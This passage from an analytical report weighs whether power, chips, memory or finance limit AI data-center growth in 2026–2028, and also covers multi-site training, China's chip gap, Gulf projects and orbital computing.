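The 14-day figure also applies only to a site that is already prepared, so the design would not speed up Meta's tents in Ohio, which are waiting for gas plants. DataOne's project in New Jersey is another reason for caution. The company relied on precast walls and extensive prefabrication to meet its four-month target. The shell went up quickly, but fitting the cooling and electrical equipment took far longer.

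## Is power the limit, or are chips, memory and money?

In late 2026, a shortage of buildings with power is delaying some large US sites. Chips and memory are also scarce, but AI companies can still borrow money to pay for all three. Forecasts that power will hold back the whole US industry are mostly for 2027 and 2028. By then, growth at the recent rate would also require spending to double or triple.

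### What makes a constraint binding?

An input is a binding constraint if having more of it would raise output now. *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research laboratory, treats usable computing as the smaller of what the chips could do and what the power supply could run. A company with 100 MW of chips and 60 MW of power can run only 60 MW of chips, so more power would raise its output but more chips would not.

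Power or chips can limit some sites even when neither is short overall. Suppose one company has 100 MW of chips and 60 MW of power, while a second has 60 MW of chips and 100 MW of power. Together they have enough power for all 160 MW of their chips, but they can run only 120 MW. The first would call power the bottleneck, and the second would say chips. If the first put its 40 MW of idle chips in the second's halls, they could run all 160 MW. Companies do trade capacity in this way. For example, Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX.

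Companies also try to have chips delivered as buildings are finished, so the two are often roughly in balance. A company then gains little from getting only more chips or only more buildings.

### How much of the growth comes from power?

A site's computing capacity is its power multiplied by the computing it gets from each watt. Epoch AI measures capacity in H100 equivalents, the performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, while the record for IT power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024:

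- Computing capacity grows by a factor of 2^(12/7), or 3.3 a year.
- Power grows by a factor of 2^(12/10), or 2.3 a year.
- Computing per watt therefore grows by a factor of 3.3 ÷ 2.3, or about 1.43 a year.

That 43% gain is close to Epoch AI's separate estimate that AI hardware becomes about 40% more efficient each year. The match is partly luck, because the doubling times are rounded to whole months and the actual gain could be anywhere from 26% to 63%.

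If power stopped growing, efficiency gains of 40% a year would still double a site's computing capacity about every two years, provided its owner kept replacing the chips. Efficiency also differs between sites of similar age. New Carlisle, which uses Amazon's own chips, had about 690,000 H100 equivalents on 910 MW of IT power in March 2026. Abilene's eight buildings, which use Nvidia chips, have about a million H100 equivalents on 824 MW, or 60% more per megawatt.

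The record for compute at a single site may grow more slowly. In mid-2026 Epoch AI projected that it would rise from 1.1 million H100 equivalents in July 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028, at Meta's Hyperion site. If the record kept doubling every seven months, it would reach 6.5 million by then. Sites that Epoch AI hadn't yet found could close part of the gap, but even the fastest gigawatt site took 16 months to build.

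### How much power will AI need worldwide?

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that AI computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If computing per watt rises by 40% a year, power has to grow 1.86-fold a year (2.6 ÷ 1.4) from the 30 GW of late 2025 to sustain that growth.

A second projection starts from spending. Companies and governments will spend almost $1 trillion on AI data centers worldwide in 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the cost of Meta's Temple site, that would pay for about 26 GW.

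| Assumption | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing grows 2.6 times a year | 30 GW | 56 GW | 103 GW | 192 GW |
| Spending stays at $1 trillion a year | 30 GW | 56 GW | 83 GW | 109 GW |

The two methods agree for 2026, although the second is rough. Temple's cost is per gigawatt of IT power, which biases the estimate low, but some of the trillion dollars probably pays for other things, which biases it high. The projections diverge quickly after 2026. Sustaining growth of 2.6 times would cost about $1.8 trillion in 2027 and $3.4 trillion in 2028.

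Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) used a faster growth trend of 3.4 times a year. If that trend continued to the end of 2028, it would require 430 GW, a third of all US generating capacity, so it almost certainly can't last that long.

### The case that power is the limit

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said on a podcast in late 2025 that his problem was now a lack of finished, powered buildings to plug chips into, rather than the supply of chips. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2024 that Meta would build bigger clusters if it could get the energy. More recently, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Hock Tan of Broadcom, which makes custom AI chips, both said that power is harder to arrange than chips or memory, according to 李's article *ASIC、存储和光模块等组件的“尾部风险”* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

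Nvidia has also acted on that view. It is guaranteeing $105 billion of OpenAI's lease payments so that SB Energy, a SoftBank-backed developer, can build data centers, according to 卜 in *AI芯片越造越多，数据中心电却不够用*. A chipmaker would have little reason to take on that risk if it expected enough data centers to open without its help.

CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* (2025) makes the broadest case that electricity is the binding constraint on US computing, and says large cloud companies couldn't power the chips they already had. US generating capacity grew by 172 GW between 2010 and 2025, to 1,318 GW, but much of the new capacity is wind and solar, which planners can't fully count on at peak demand. PJM credits coal plants with 84% of their rated output and solar with 13%, so replacing 1 GW of coal takes about 6.5 GW of solar. CSIS applied PJM's ratings to the whole country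 and found no growth in dependable capacity since 2010. PJM, MISO and NERC have all warned of shrinking reserves.

In the most widely reported forecast, the bank Morgan Stanley expects US data center developers to be 32 GW short of power through 2028, or 34% of what they need, according to The Tribune's *AI race may depend more on access to power, infrastructure*. That implies they need about 94 GW of new power in three years, of which 62 GW would be available. The forecast already accounts for on-site generation, which the bank estimates at about 19 GW from gas turbines and engines and 6 GW from fuel cells, according to 李.

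Because AI capacity is growing so fast, a power shortfall of a third amounts to a fairly short delay. If the US had 20 GW of AI capacity at the end of 2025, it would have 114 GW at the end of 2028 with all the power it needs, or 82 GW with the shortfall. With full power, it would have reached 82 GW about seven months earlier. The delay would be longer if the shortfall grew to 68 GW by 2029, which the bank thinks is possible.

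Morgan Stanley doesn't expect the power shortage to threaten Nvidia's or Broadcom's 2027 forecasts, because both know where their chips will go and can sell more abroad, according to CNA's *Nvidia, Broadcom shielded as AI power crunch hits chip supply chain*. The bank thinks makers of memory and optical parts are more exposed to cancelled orders. In November it estimated that about 5 GW of US data center capacity would slip to 2029, but it still expected the big cloud companies to keep most of their spending plans, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving* (2026).

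Some claims of a power shortage are much weaker. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* relies on a report by the insurance broker Howden, which found that data center demand has grown by 19% a year since 2000 and the grid by 2%. The factor of ten compares these growth rates, not amounts of power. Data centers now account for about 5% of the grid, so 19% growth adds about 1% of the grid's size each year, half the grid's own 2% growth.

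### Epoch AI's case that power matters less

In December 2025 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI argued that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing, so AI companies can outbid other customers or turn to more expensive sources.

Figures from Anthropic's recent deals support the point about cost. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), investors lent $34.5 billion to buy more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems, which Anthropic will lease for five years. Other lenders provided $15.2 billion for 1.43 GW of buildings. Leaving out interest and staff, 1 GW costs roughly:

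| Item | Cost per year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and racks, over 5 years | $6.9 billion | 83% |
| Building, over 15 years | $0.7 billion | 8% |
| Electricity at $80 per megawatt-hour | $0.7 billion | 8% |

Running the site on its own gas plant would cost about $390 million a year more than grid power, raising the total by about 5%.

CSIS cites xAI's rented turbines in Memphis as evidence that power was scarce enough for xAI to pay far more than the grid price. The turbines also support Epoch AI's position, because they show that a company willing to pay could get power within months. Both points are true, and the disagreement is about how many companies can do the same. When one company outbids another for a turbine, its own site opens sooner, but the total number of turbines stays the same. The AI industry as a whole gets more turbines only if factories make more or other buyers, such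 as utilities, go without.

Events in 2026 support Epoch AI's argument as it applies to the richest companies. The first three gigawatt-scale sites opened within four months of the dates Epoch AI had forecast, one of them on grid power. TechRadar reports that Anthropic is spending $3.4 billion on gas turbines for its sites. SemiAnalysis estimates that a complete plant costs $5 billion per gigawatt, so that sum would pay for about 700 MW.

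But some of the largest spenders on AI are still held up by permits and construction time. Oracle's 1.3 GW site in Wisconsin may not get full power until October 2028, or spring 2029 in a bad case, because the approval process for its transmission line had to start again, according to 李. Meta's finished tents in Ohio are waiting for gas plants, and Project Jupiter in New Mexico is waiting for a pipeline. Labour may be a limit too. 李 cites a CSIS estimate that the existing US workforce can build only 10 to 20 GW of gas plants a year, while Morgan Stanley's forecast implies that data centers need about 31 GW a year from all sources.

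The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) offers another argument against a power limit. It concludes from the Duke University study of spare grid capacity that about 100 GW of data centers could connect in the near term without new power plants or power line upgrades. The study left out transmission, so it doesn't support that full conclusion.

Epoch AI was previously more worried about power. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reported Epoch AI's view that companies could probably get the chips and money for the largest AI supercomputers, but might run short of power by 2030. The two positions are compatible if companies can get power at a high price for a few years, but then cannot get enough for a single site.

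### Are the demand forecasts inflated?

Amory Lovins, a physicist known for his work on energy efficiency, argued in 2025 that uncertain forecasts of AI's power needs could lead to hundreds of billions of dollars of overbuilding. He pointed out that new data centers accounted for only about 5% of the growth in world electricity use in 2024, and that developers would never build many of the sites they had proposed.

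He was right about the proposals, since utilities' queues contain phantom requests. In *The AI infrastructure paradox*, Forss (2026) also calls announced demand a poor guide to lasting investment. The world share is less relevant, because a data center in Virginia can't use electricity from a power plant in India.

Chip forecasts may contain the same kind of double counting. OpenAI's Sam Altman warned in November 2026 that several chipmakers were planning on large orders from the same few customers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Fakti's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*. Morgan Stanley's estimate of the power shortfall depends on its forecast of chip sales, so if that forecast is too high, the estimate is too.

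Forecasts of AI's actual power use have been more accurate. According to Pandey and colleagues, SemiAnalysis predicted in early 2024 that US AI demand would grow from about 3 GW in 2023 to more than 28 GW by 2026. If the US has about 60% of the world's 56 GW at the end of 2026, the actual figure will be about 34 GW. Anthropic, which wanted faster permits, said in 2025 that the US AI industry would need at least 50 GW by 2028, an estimate that now looks low.

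Demand for AI's output is growing even faster than chips' capacity to produce it. Epoch AI found that the number of tokens processed, both by Google and by all providers together, had been growing about tenfold a year, while the chips' capacity to produce them had been growing 3.4-fold. Those counts mix large models with small ones that need less computing, so the real gap may be narrower. Still, there is little evidence that AI companies lack customers for the computing they can switch on today. Lovins's warning applies more to power plants ordered now for the 2030s, since they will run for decades whether or not the demand lasts.

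### Chips and memory

AI chips require advanced silicon, high-bandwidth memory, and packaging that joins the two on a shared base, all of which are scarce. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, and its customers were still asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, also says demand exceeds supply and expects revenue to grow by more than 80% in 2027, Fakti reports. Packaging can hold back new designs even when silicon is available, as it reportedly did with Nvidia's Rubin Ultra.

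Yet chip output can rise quickly once the factories exist. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second, according to Epoch AI. Because the newer chips are also faster, the computing power it shipped doubled to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. One quarter's shipments therefore had nearly twice the capacity of the largest AI site, and no utility can expand that fast.

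Memory is the tightest part of the chip supply. Altman guessed in November that the price of DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, had risen five- to sevenfold, according to Infobae's *Quiero que la gente tenga mucha RAM* (2026). Micron has already sold more than 75% of what it will deliver in its 2027 financial year.

AI companies have coped partly by outbidding other buyers. The research firm IDC expects shipments of personal computers to fall by 11.3% in 2026 and their average price to rise by 17%, Infobae reports. Outbidding other customers for electricity is harder, because regulators protect households from higher bills and blackouts.

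More memory can also make up for a shortage of power. Epoch AI worked through the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters:

- At half a byte per parameter, the model takes up 500 gigabytes.
- A Blackwell rack reads 576 terabytes a second from memory, so reading the whole model takes 0.87 milliseconds. It has to do this for every token it writes, however many users share the rack.
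- With 500 users and fairly short requests, reading the model and the users' data takes about 1.1 milliseconds per token. The calculations take only about 0.2.

The rack's processors therefore spend most of their time waiting for data from memory while generating text, and faster memory would let the rack generate more with little extra power. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which work through long documents and many steps, grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times. The output users get from each gigawatt is growing by more than 40% a year.

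The shortages may end in a different order from the one in which they began:

| Shortage | Forecast | Source of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and memory | Eases in late 2027 or early 2028 | TechRadar |
| Memory | No relief before the end of 2027 | IDC |
| Memory | Could last until 2030 | SK Hynix, a memory maker |
| US power | Grows from 32 GW through 2028 to 68 GW by 2029 | Morgan Stanley |

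If the earlier dates for chips and memory are right, power will become the tighter limit in the US around 2028. If SK Hynix's date is right, both will stay scarce for the rest of the decade, but SK Hynix makes memory and benefits when customers expect a long shortage and sign long contracts.

### Money

Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Its main evidence is that lenders provided nearly $50 billion for a building program that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year.

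Larger companies made those loans safer. Broadcom promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stopped paying, and Google gave similar support for the buildings. Lenders charged 5.75% on the largest part of the debt that Broadcom backed, which was $24 billion, and 8.5% on the part it didn't back. At 8.5%, that $24 billion would have cost Anthropic's side another $660 million a year in interest, nearly as much as the electricity bill for a gigawatt.

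Companies without such backing are under more strain. The cloud company CoreWeave paid $846 million in interest in the third quarter of 2026, and its shares had fallen by a third since January, according to Fakti. The Information called capital, not computing, the main bottleneck when it introduced a panel of executives from CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda. All three companies have to raise large sums to buy the AI chips they rent out, so the description fits them better than it fits Google or Microsoft.

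Smaller developers often struggle to get power because they are short of money. Morgan Stanley finds that companies with strong credit are getting electricity sooner, probably because utilities ask for collateral and turbine makers want payment in advance.

Even rich companies limit what they order, because chip leases last for years and demand could be lower than expected. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, said, "If you buy too much compute, you go out of business," and added that a company that buys too little can't serve its customers (Phillips, 2026, *Anthropic’s CFO Reveals the Compute Gamble That Could Sink Any AI Company*).

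Money could become a tighter limit for the industry as a whole. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, faster than the world's total capacity, so both are taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI points out that this can't continue for long, because once the leading companies use most of the world's AI computing, they can grow only as fast as the total. Expanding that total already costs almost $1 trillion a year, and doing it faster would take dramatic changes in the economy.

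### Are finished chips waiting for power?

If power were already the main limit, unused chips should be piling up in warehouses. Nadella said in 2025 that Microsoft had such a stockpile, and Morgan Stanley wrote in 2026 that companies were making more chips than there were places to put them. Neither said how many chips were idle.

The closest figure is the reported total of nearly $350 billion in assets that AI companies own but haven't yet put into service. Much of that may be unfinished buildings and equipment that crews are still installing. The total equals about four months of spending at almost $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI allows five months between a finished roof and running computers, so a total of this size is normal for an industry building this fast.

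Buyers also avoid holding idle chips. Amazon typically buys servers only a few months before a data center opens, according to *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026). A power shortage would therefore appear first as postponed orders. But Nvidia's revenue rose 12% between its second and third quarters, though the company warns in its latest results that shortages of land, power, buildings or capital could hurt future sales.

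There is also little evidence of the opposite problem, data halls that have power but no chips. Altman says memory, rack assembly, data center capacity and "some random component" (in translation) have each held OpenAI back at different times. That fits an industry in which several inputs are nearly in balance and the scarcest one keeps changing.

BloombergNEF suggests that companies short of power could replace old chips with newer ones in the same halls, as Bryant reports. If the work done per unit of electricity rises 40% a year, chips three years newer do 2.7 times as much with the same power. Operators would be making this swap widely if power were the only scarce input. But Colossus 1 had the same capacity in May 2026 as in July 2025, about 280,000 H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI. Its owner had instead found a tenant for the existing chips, which suggests that even older chips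 are still too valuable to switch off.

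## Can the computing be moved to where the power is?

Companies can split AI training between distant sites and spread inference out even more easily, so no single place has to supply all the power. Dedicated links between the sites would add only about 1% to the cost of a 10 GW training run. Building abroad is harder because the US restricts exports of advanced chips. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei's large site at Horinger has only 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American site.

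### What the sites have to exchange

The simplest way to split a training run between sites is data parallelism, in which each site holds a full copy of the model. Each site calculates a gradient from its share of a batch of text. The gradient has one number for each parameter, which shows which way to adjust that parameter. The sites average their gradients, make the same update to their copies and start the next batch.

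The amount of data the sites exchange depends on the size of the model. For a model with a trillion parameters, a gradient stored at 16 bits per parameter is 16 terabits. Sending it over a 100 Gb/s link takes 160 seconds, while the computing for each batch may take only a few seconds. The sites therefore need much faster links or must exchange less data. Tensor parallelism needs far more frequent exchanges, so engineers keep it inside the rack.

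### Epoch AI's 10 GW design

In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* set out a 10 GW training run across 23 sites in the eastern US. Each site would stand near a gas plant with 300 to 800 MW to spare, and a 4,800 km ring of fibre would connect them. The design uses a far larger model than any known today:

- The model has 72 trillion parameters, so each gradient is about 1,150 terabits.
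- Training on 2,000 trillion tokens, in batches of 1.1 billion, takes about 1.8 million steps. To finish in 100 days, each step can take at most 4.8 seconds.
- A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel around the ring.
- Links of 6,000 Tb/s can send the gradient in about 190 milliseconds, for a total of roughly 0.21 seconds per step.

The exchange takes less than 5% of the computing time, so it would add at most five days to the run. Each link would need 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI estimates that the whole network would cost $410 million. The buildings would cost $90 billion and the racks $150 billion.

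That estimate covers fibre and switches but not the optical transceivers at the ends of the links. The ring would need about 345,000 transceivers running at 800 Gb/s each. If each long-distance transceiver cost $10,000, they would add about $3.5 billion, or 1.4% of the cost of the buildings and racks, and the network would still cost far less than the computers.

The power supply is less certain. The estimated spare capacity of the 23 plants is 10.03 GW in total, which leaves almost no margin. Many of these plants run mainly at peak demand and are idle for most of the year. One in Maryland produces just 2% of what it could. Most are in areas where PJM runs the grid, and PJM is already short of capacity at peak demand, so the data centers would probably have to cut their use when the grid needed those plants. Epoch AI itself doubts that these particular plants could supply so much power, and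 uses them to show that spare capacity exists nearby.

Splitting a run also creates more work, because long links can fail, engineers have to coordinate more equipment, and the developer needs permits in many places. A single large site can run training methods that need more communication. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to build the largest single sites they can before they split training on this scale. It expects runs above 10 GW to use several sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each.

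### Exchanging updates less often

Sites can use much slower links if they don't exchange gradients at every step. In DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then shares only the total change in its parameters. The sites average these changes, update a common model and continue training. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites an experiment in which exchanging changes every 500 steps cut the data sent by a factor of 500 with only a small loss in performance.

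Suppose the sites in the 10 GW design exchanged updates every 100 steps, or about every 500 seconds, and used 4 bits per parameter instead of 16. Each update would be 288 terabits. If the sites sent it in the background while they trained, each link would need about 0.6 Tb/s, a ten-thousandth of the original 6,000 Tb/s.

But the copies drift apart between exchanges, which makes training less effective. Epoch AI cites research in which going from one group of chips to eight had the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If the efficiency loss kept growing at that rate, 23 sites would need about 1.8 times as much compute. A 100-day run would take 84 days longer, compared with five in the design that exchanges every gradient, so a company that can afford its own fibre is better off using it.

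Newer results suggest a smaller penalty. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, 2026) describes Google's version, which divides the model into 24 fragments and exchanges one per step. The sites keep training while a central program merges updates from whichever sites are ready. In the paper's simulation of eight data centers, this cut the bandwidth needed from 198 to 0.84 Gb/s. In separate training experiments, the models averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, against 64.4% with conventional training.

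Training with Google's method also loses less time to chip failures. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, conventional training did useful work 58% of the time, even when it could continue without the failed machines. Google's method, with the chips split into eight independent groups, did useful work 88% of the time. This gives companies a reason to use the method even within one site.

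Other groups have trained models over ordinary internet connections. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what was then the largest such run. Up to 20 contributors trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent 70 seconds exchanging compressed updates. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) instead split the model itself across 330 contributors' machines, most with consumer GPUs. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes training across three supercomputers that exchanged updates every 1,000 steps.

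| Run | Parameters | Connection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, four US regions | 12 billion | 2 to 5 Gb/s | Over 20 times faster than conventional methods |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | At most 0.5 Gb/s down, 0.11 Gb/s up | Computing 94.5% of the time |
| Agora's Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | Internet | 63% of the efficiency of a central cluster |
| Three supercomputers | One small model | Not stated | Clearly worse at predicting text than a model from one site |

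These runs are tiny compared with frontier training. If each contributor used the minimum of eight GPUs, Covenant-72B used 160 GPUs, which would fill just over two Blackwell racks. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, it used about a thousandth of the computing that went into xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. The model performs about as well as Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Google has compared the method with conventional training only up to 9 billion parameters, so nobody has publicly shown that it matches conventional training at the frontier.

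### What AI companies do

Large companies already train models across several sites, but they connect those sites with their own fast networks. According to Lockwood's *Multicluster training*, Google trained Gemini this way, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as another example. Epoch AI believes Google used neighbouring buildings for Gemini 2.5, but it also cites a test in which Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart.

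Microsoft's network covers similar distances. In November 2025 it announced that it had linked its Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and near Atlanta, about 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* A signal takes about 6 milliseconds to travel that far through fibre. Microsoft said it had 120,000 miles of dedicated fibre for the network and planned to connect more sites.

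Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* gives land and power as the reasons for building data centers so far apart. Mark Russinovich, a senior Microsoft engineer, said that training now needs several data centers' worth of equipment. But Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says the network also lets the company assign different jobs to different sites, so the link between the two sites doesn't show that a single training run regularly uses both. Microsoft's announcement also gives no measurement of the slowdown from splitting a run between them.

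Events since then fit Epoch AI's forecast that bigger single sites would come first. Colossus 2 has passed 1.2 GW of IT power, and Meta plans an even larger site at Hyperion. Even if Microsoft links its sites, it may still want each one to be as large as the local grid allows.

Splitting a run across sites helps most when the local grid is the problem, and less when a whole region is short of generation, because ten 100 MW sites draw as much from the region's power plants as one 1 GW site. To avoid a regional shortage, a company has to spread its sites across several grids.

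### Why inference is easier to spread

Inference needs far less communication between sites than training because each user's request is a separate job. A site with its own copy of the model can answer without contacting any other, so only the request and the reply cross the network. A thousand-word reply is about six kilobytes of text. Crossing a network the size of Epoch AI's adds about 25 milliseconds, which users would hardly notice because they often wait seconds for a reply to start.

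Some training can be spread out in the same way. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and a program scores the results and uses them to improve the model. The attempts are inference, so separate sites can produce them. Those sites can use a version of the model two to five updates old while the new one is being sent. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes 80 seconds to send over a 100 Gb/s link.

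INTELLECT-2, a 2025 project by Prime Intellect, trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way. According to Epoch AI, the machines that generated attempts used four times as much computing as those that updated the model. As companies do more reinforcement learning, more of their training can therefore move to smaller sites with spare power.

### China has the power but not the chips

China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the US in 2025, according to Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, an opinion article on a trading site. Much of the new capacity was wind and solar, so China's lead in dependable power is smaller. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) also puts China ahead in energy, but it puts the G7 countries and their partners far ahead in semiconductors.

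Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest known AI data centers in China. Crews began clearing the land in October 2023, and three buildings were running by August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). In November, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the site's computing capacity at 7% of that of Colossus 2:

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Colossus 2's lead |
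|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 170 MW | 1,246 MW | 7.3 times |
| Computing, in H100 equivalents | 81,000 | About 1.16 million | 14 times |
| H100 equivalents per megawatt | About 480 | About 930 | 2 times |

Less efficient chips thus account for a factor of about two, and the site's smaller size accounts for the rest. The newest Nvidia chips have a larger advantage, at about 2.5 times as much computing per watt, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate in Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. The gap may widen at Horinger's next building, which Epoch AI expects to add 135 MW in early 2028 but only 37,000 H100 equivalents, or about 270 per megawatt.

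Jensen Huang of Nvidia has argued that China can make up for weaker chips by using four or ten times as many, because its energy is cheap (ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*). Huang wants to sell chips to China, so he benefits if export controls seem pointless. His argument works only if China can make enough chips. Matching Colossus 2 with Huawei's Ascend 910C, which has about 76% of an H100's performance, would take 1.5 million chips and 2.4 GW of IT power. China could probably supply the power, but ChinaTalk estimates 910C production at 300,000 to 600,000 a year, so one such site would use two and a half to five years of output.

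Export controls are a large part of the reason, because they keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, therefore has to use an older process. Heffernan cites an estimate that only 26% of SMIC's chips from this process work, compared with 90% at TSMC. High-bandwidth memory is even scarcer. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply of usable memory in 2028, it would still produce only about 11% as much computing capacity as Nvidia. Chinese chips also have less reliable software, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

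Chinese companies partly avoid the chip shortage by renting computers in other countries, even though power is easier to get in China. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that China has access to the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, including about 1 million through foreign cloud services, ServerNews reports. The institute expects the foreign total to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

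China could also use its spare power if the US sold it more chips. Since January 2026 Washington has considered licences for Nvidia's H200, on conditions that include independent testing in the US. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, says 3 million H200s would give China more computing than it could make itself before 2028 or 2029. At about 1.3 kW per GPU, they would need roughly 4 GW. But according to a Reuters report that Heffernan cites, China has told state-funded data centers to use domestic chips, so Nvidia may sell far fewer even with licences.

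China's experience shows that plentiful electricity isn't enough to build the largest AI sites. But it provides little evidence about whether American companies, which can buy far more chips, have enough power.

### The Gulf states

The Gulf states have fuel, sunlight and money, but they need US permission to buy advanced chips. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the US announced a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi, where OpenAI and its partners plan to build 1 GW. Humain, a Saudi state-owned company, announced plans for up to 500 MW of data centers with Nvidia chips.

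In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised Humain and the Emirati company G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 GPUs each. That many GPUs would fill about 490 racks and draw 66 MW, just over 1% of the power planned for the Abu Dhabi campus. Filling the whole campus would take dozens of licences of that size. Chillers also need more power in Abu Dhabi's heat.

The war in Iran has made the Gulf riskier. Sites there are within range of Iranian missiles, and ships carrying heavy equipment must pass through the Strait of Hormuz to reach many Gulf ports. In April 2026 Epoch AI warned that a long crisis there could also disrupt Gulf investment in AI. This could affect American sites, because the Abu Dhabi fund MGX is one of Stargate's founding investors.

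### Data centers in orbit

Solar panels in some orbits get sunlight almost all the time, and a satellite needs no grid connection. At 25% efficiency, about 2.9 square kilometres of panels would supply 1 GW. The heat could leave only as radiation, since space has no air or water. A radiator at 60°C gives off about 1.25 kW per square metre from its two sides, so 1 GW would need about 0.8 square kilometres. Launch is the larger obstacle. A Blackwell rack weighs about 11 kg per kilowatt, and if panels, radiators and other parts brought that to 20 kg, a 1 GW system would weigh 20,000 tonnes. At $1,500 per kilogram, launching it would cost $30 billion, six times the estimated cost of a gas plant for a site on the ground. The launch price would have to fall to about $250 per kilogram to match the gas plant. Existing systems are much smaller. China's Three-Body Computing constellation connects its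 satellites with 100 Gb/s laser links and had ten AI models on board by February 2026, according to China in Space's *China's Space Enterprises Quietly Lead in-Space AI Compute Capabilities*. Its first 12 satellites have about as much computing capacity as two or three H100s.

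## Would a slower buildout slow AI progress?

A one-year delay in new power would probably set frontier AI back by four to nine months, if computing and software keep improving at recent rates. New power lets AI companies run more chips, which they use to serve customers and to run the experiments and training that lead to better models. A company short of power can make up part of the loss by taking chips from other users or by getting more out of the chips it has.

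### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

Epoch AI estimates that frontier AI companies used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025, so they could keep expanding their computing for a while even if the world total stopped growing. A company that started with 10% of a fixed total and tripled its computing every year would hold 30% after a year and 40% after 15 months. But if all the frontier companies together started with 25% and grew at that rate, they would need the entire total after 15 months.

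The frontier companies probably have less room than that now, because Anthropic and OpenAI have been adding computing faster than the world as a whole. If the frontier companies' computing grew 3.5-fold in 2026 and the world total grew 2.6-fold, their share rose from 25% to about a third, leaving room for one more year of tripling. The actual room is smaller, because Chinese companies, governments and rivals own some of the remaining chips and won't sell access to them.

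Frontier companies can afford to outbid many other users. Their combined revenue grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

A company can also move chips between its own uses. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A training run that continued the pattern of earlier GPT releases would have required 10²⁷ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and used about half of those GPUs for three months. OpenAI needed them for experiments and customers, and it trained GPT-5 with less pretraining compute than the model before it.

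### Better software on the same chips

Algorithmic progress lets a developer train an equally good model with less computing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates:

| Source | Time for the computing needed to halve | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, from the prices of open models | 7.5 months | 3 times |
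| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, a guess from 2025 | 6 months | 4 times |

Software therefore contributes at least as much each year as the 2.6-fold growth in physical computing. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms (IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*).

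A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs little power. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calculated that 300 MW of H100s could do about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months. At that rate, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 23 MW for three months, or around 2% of a gigawatt site's power. Most of a frontier company's power must therefore go to experiments, larger runs and customers.

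### OpenAI's pretraining loss

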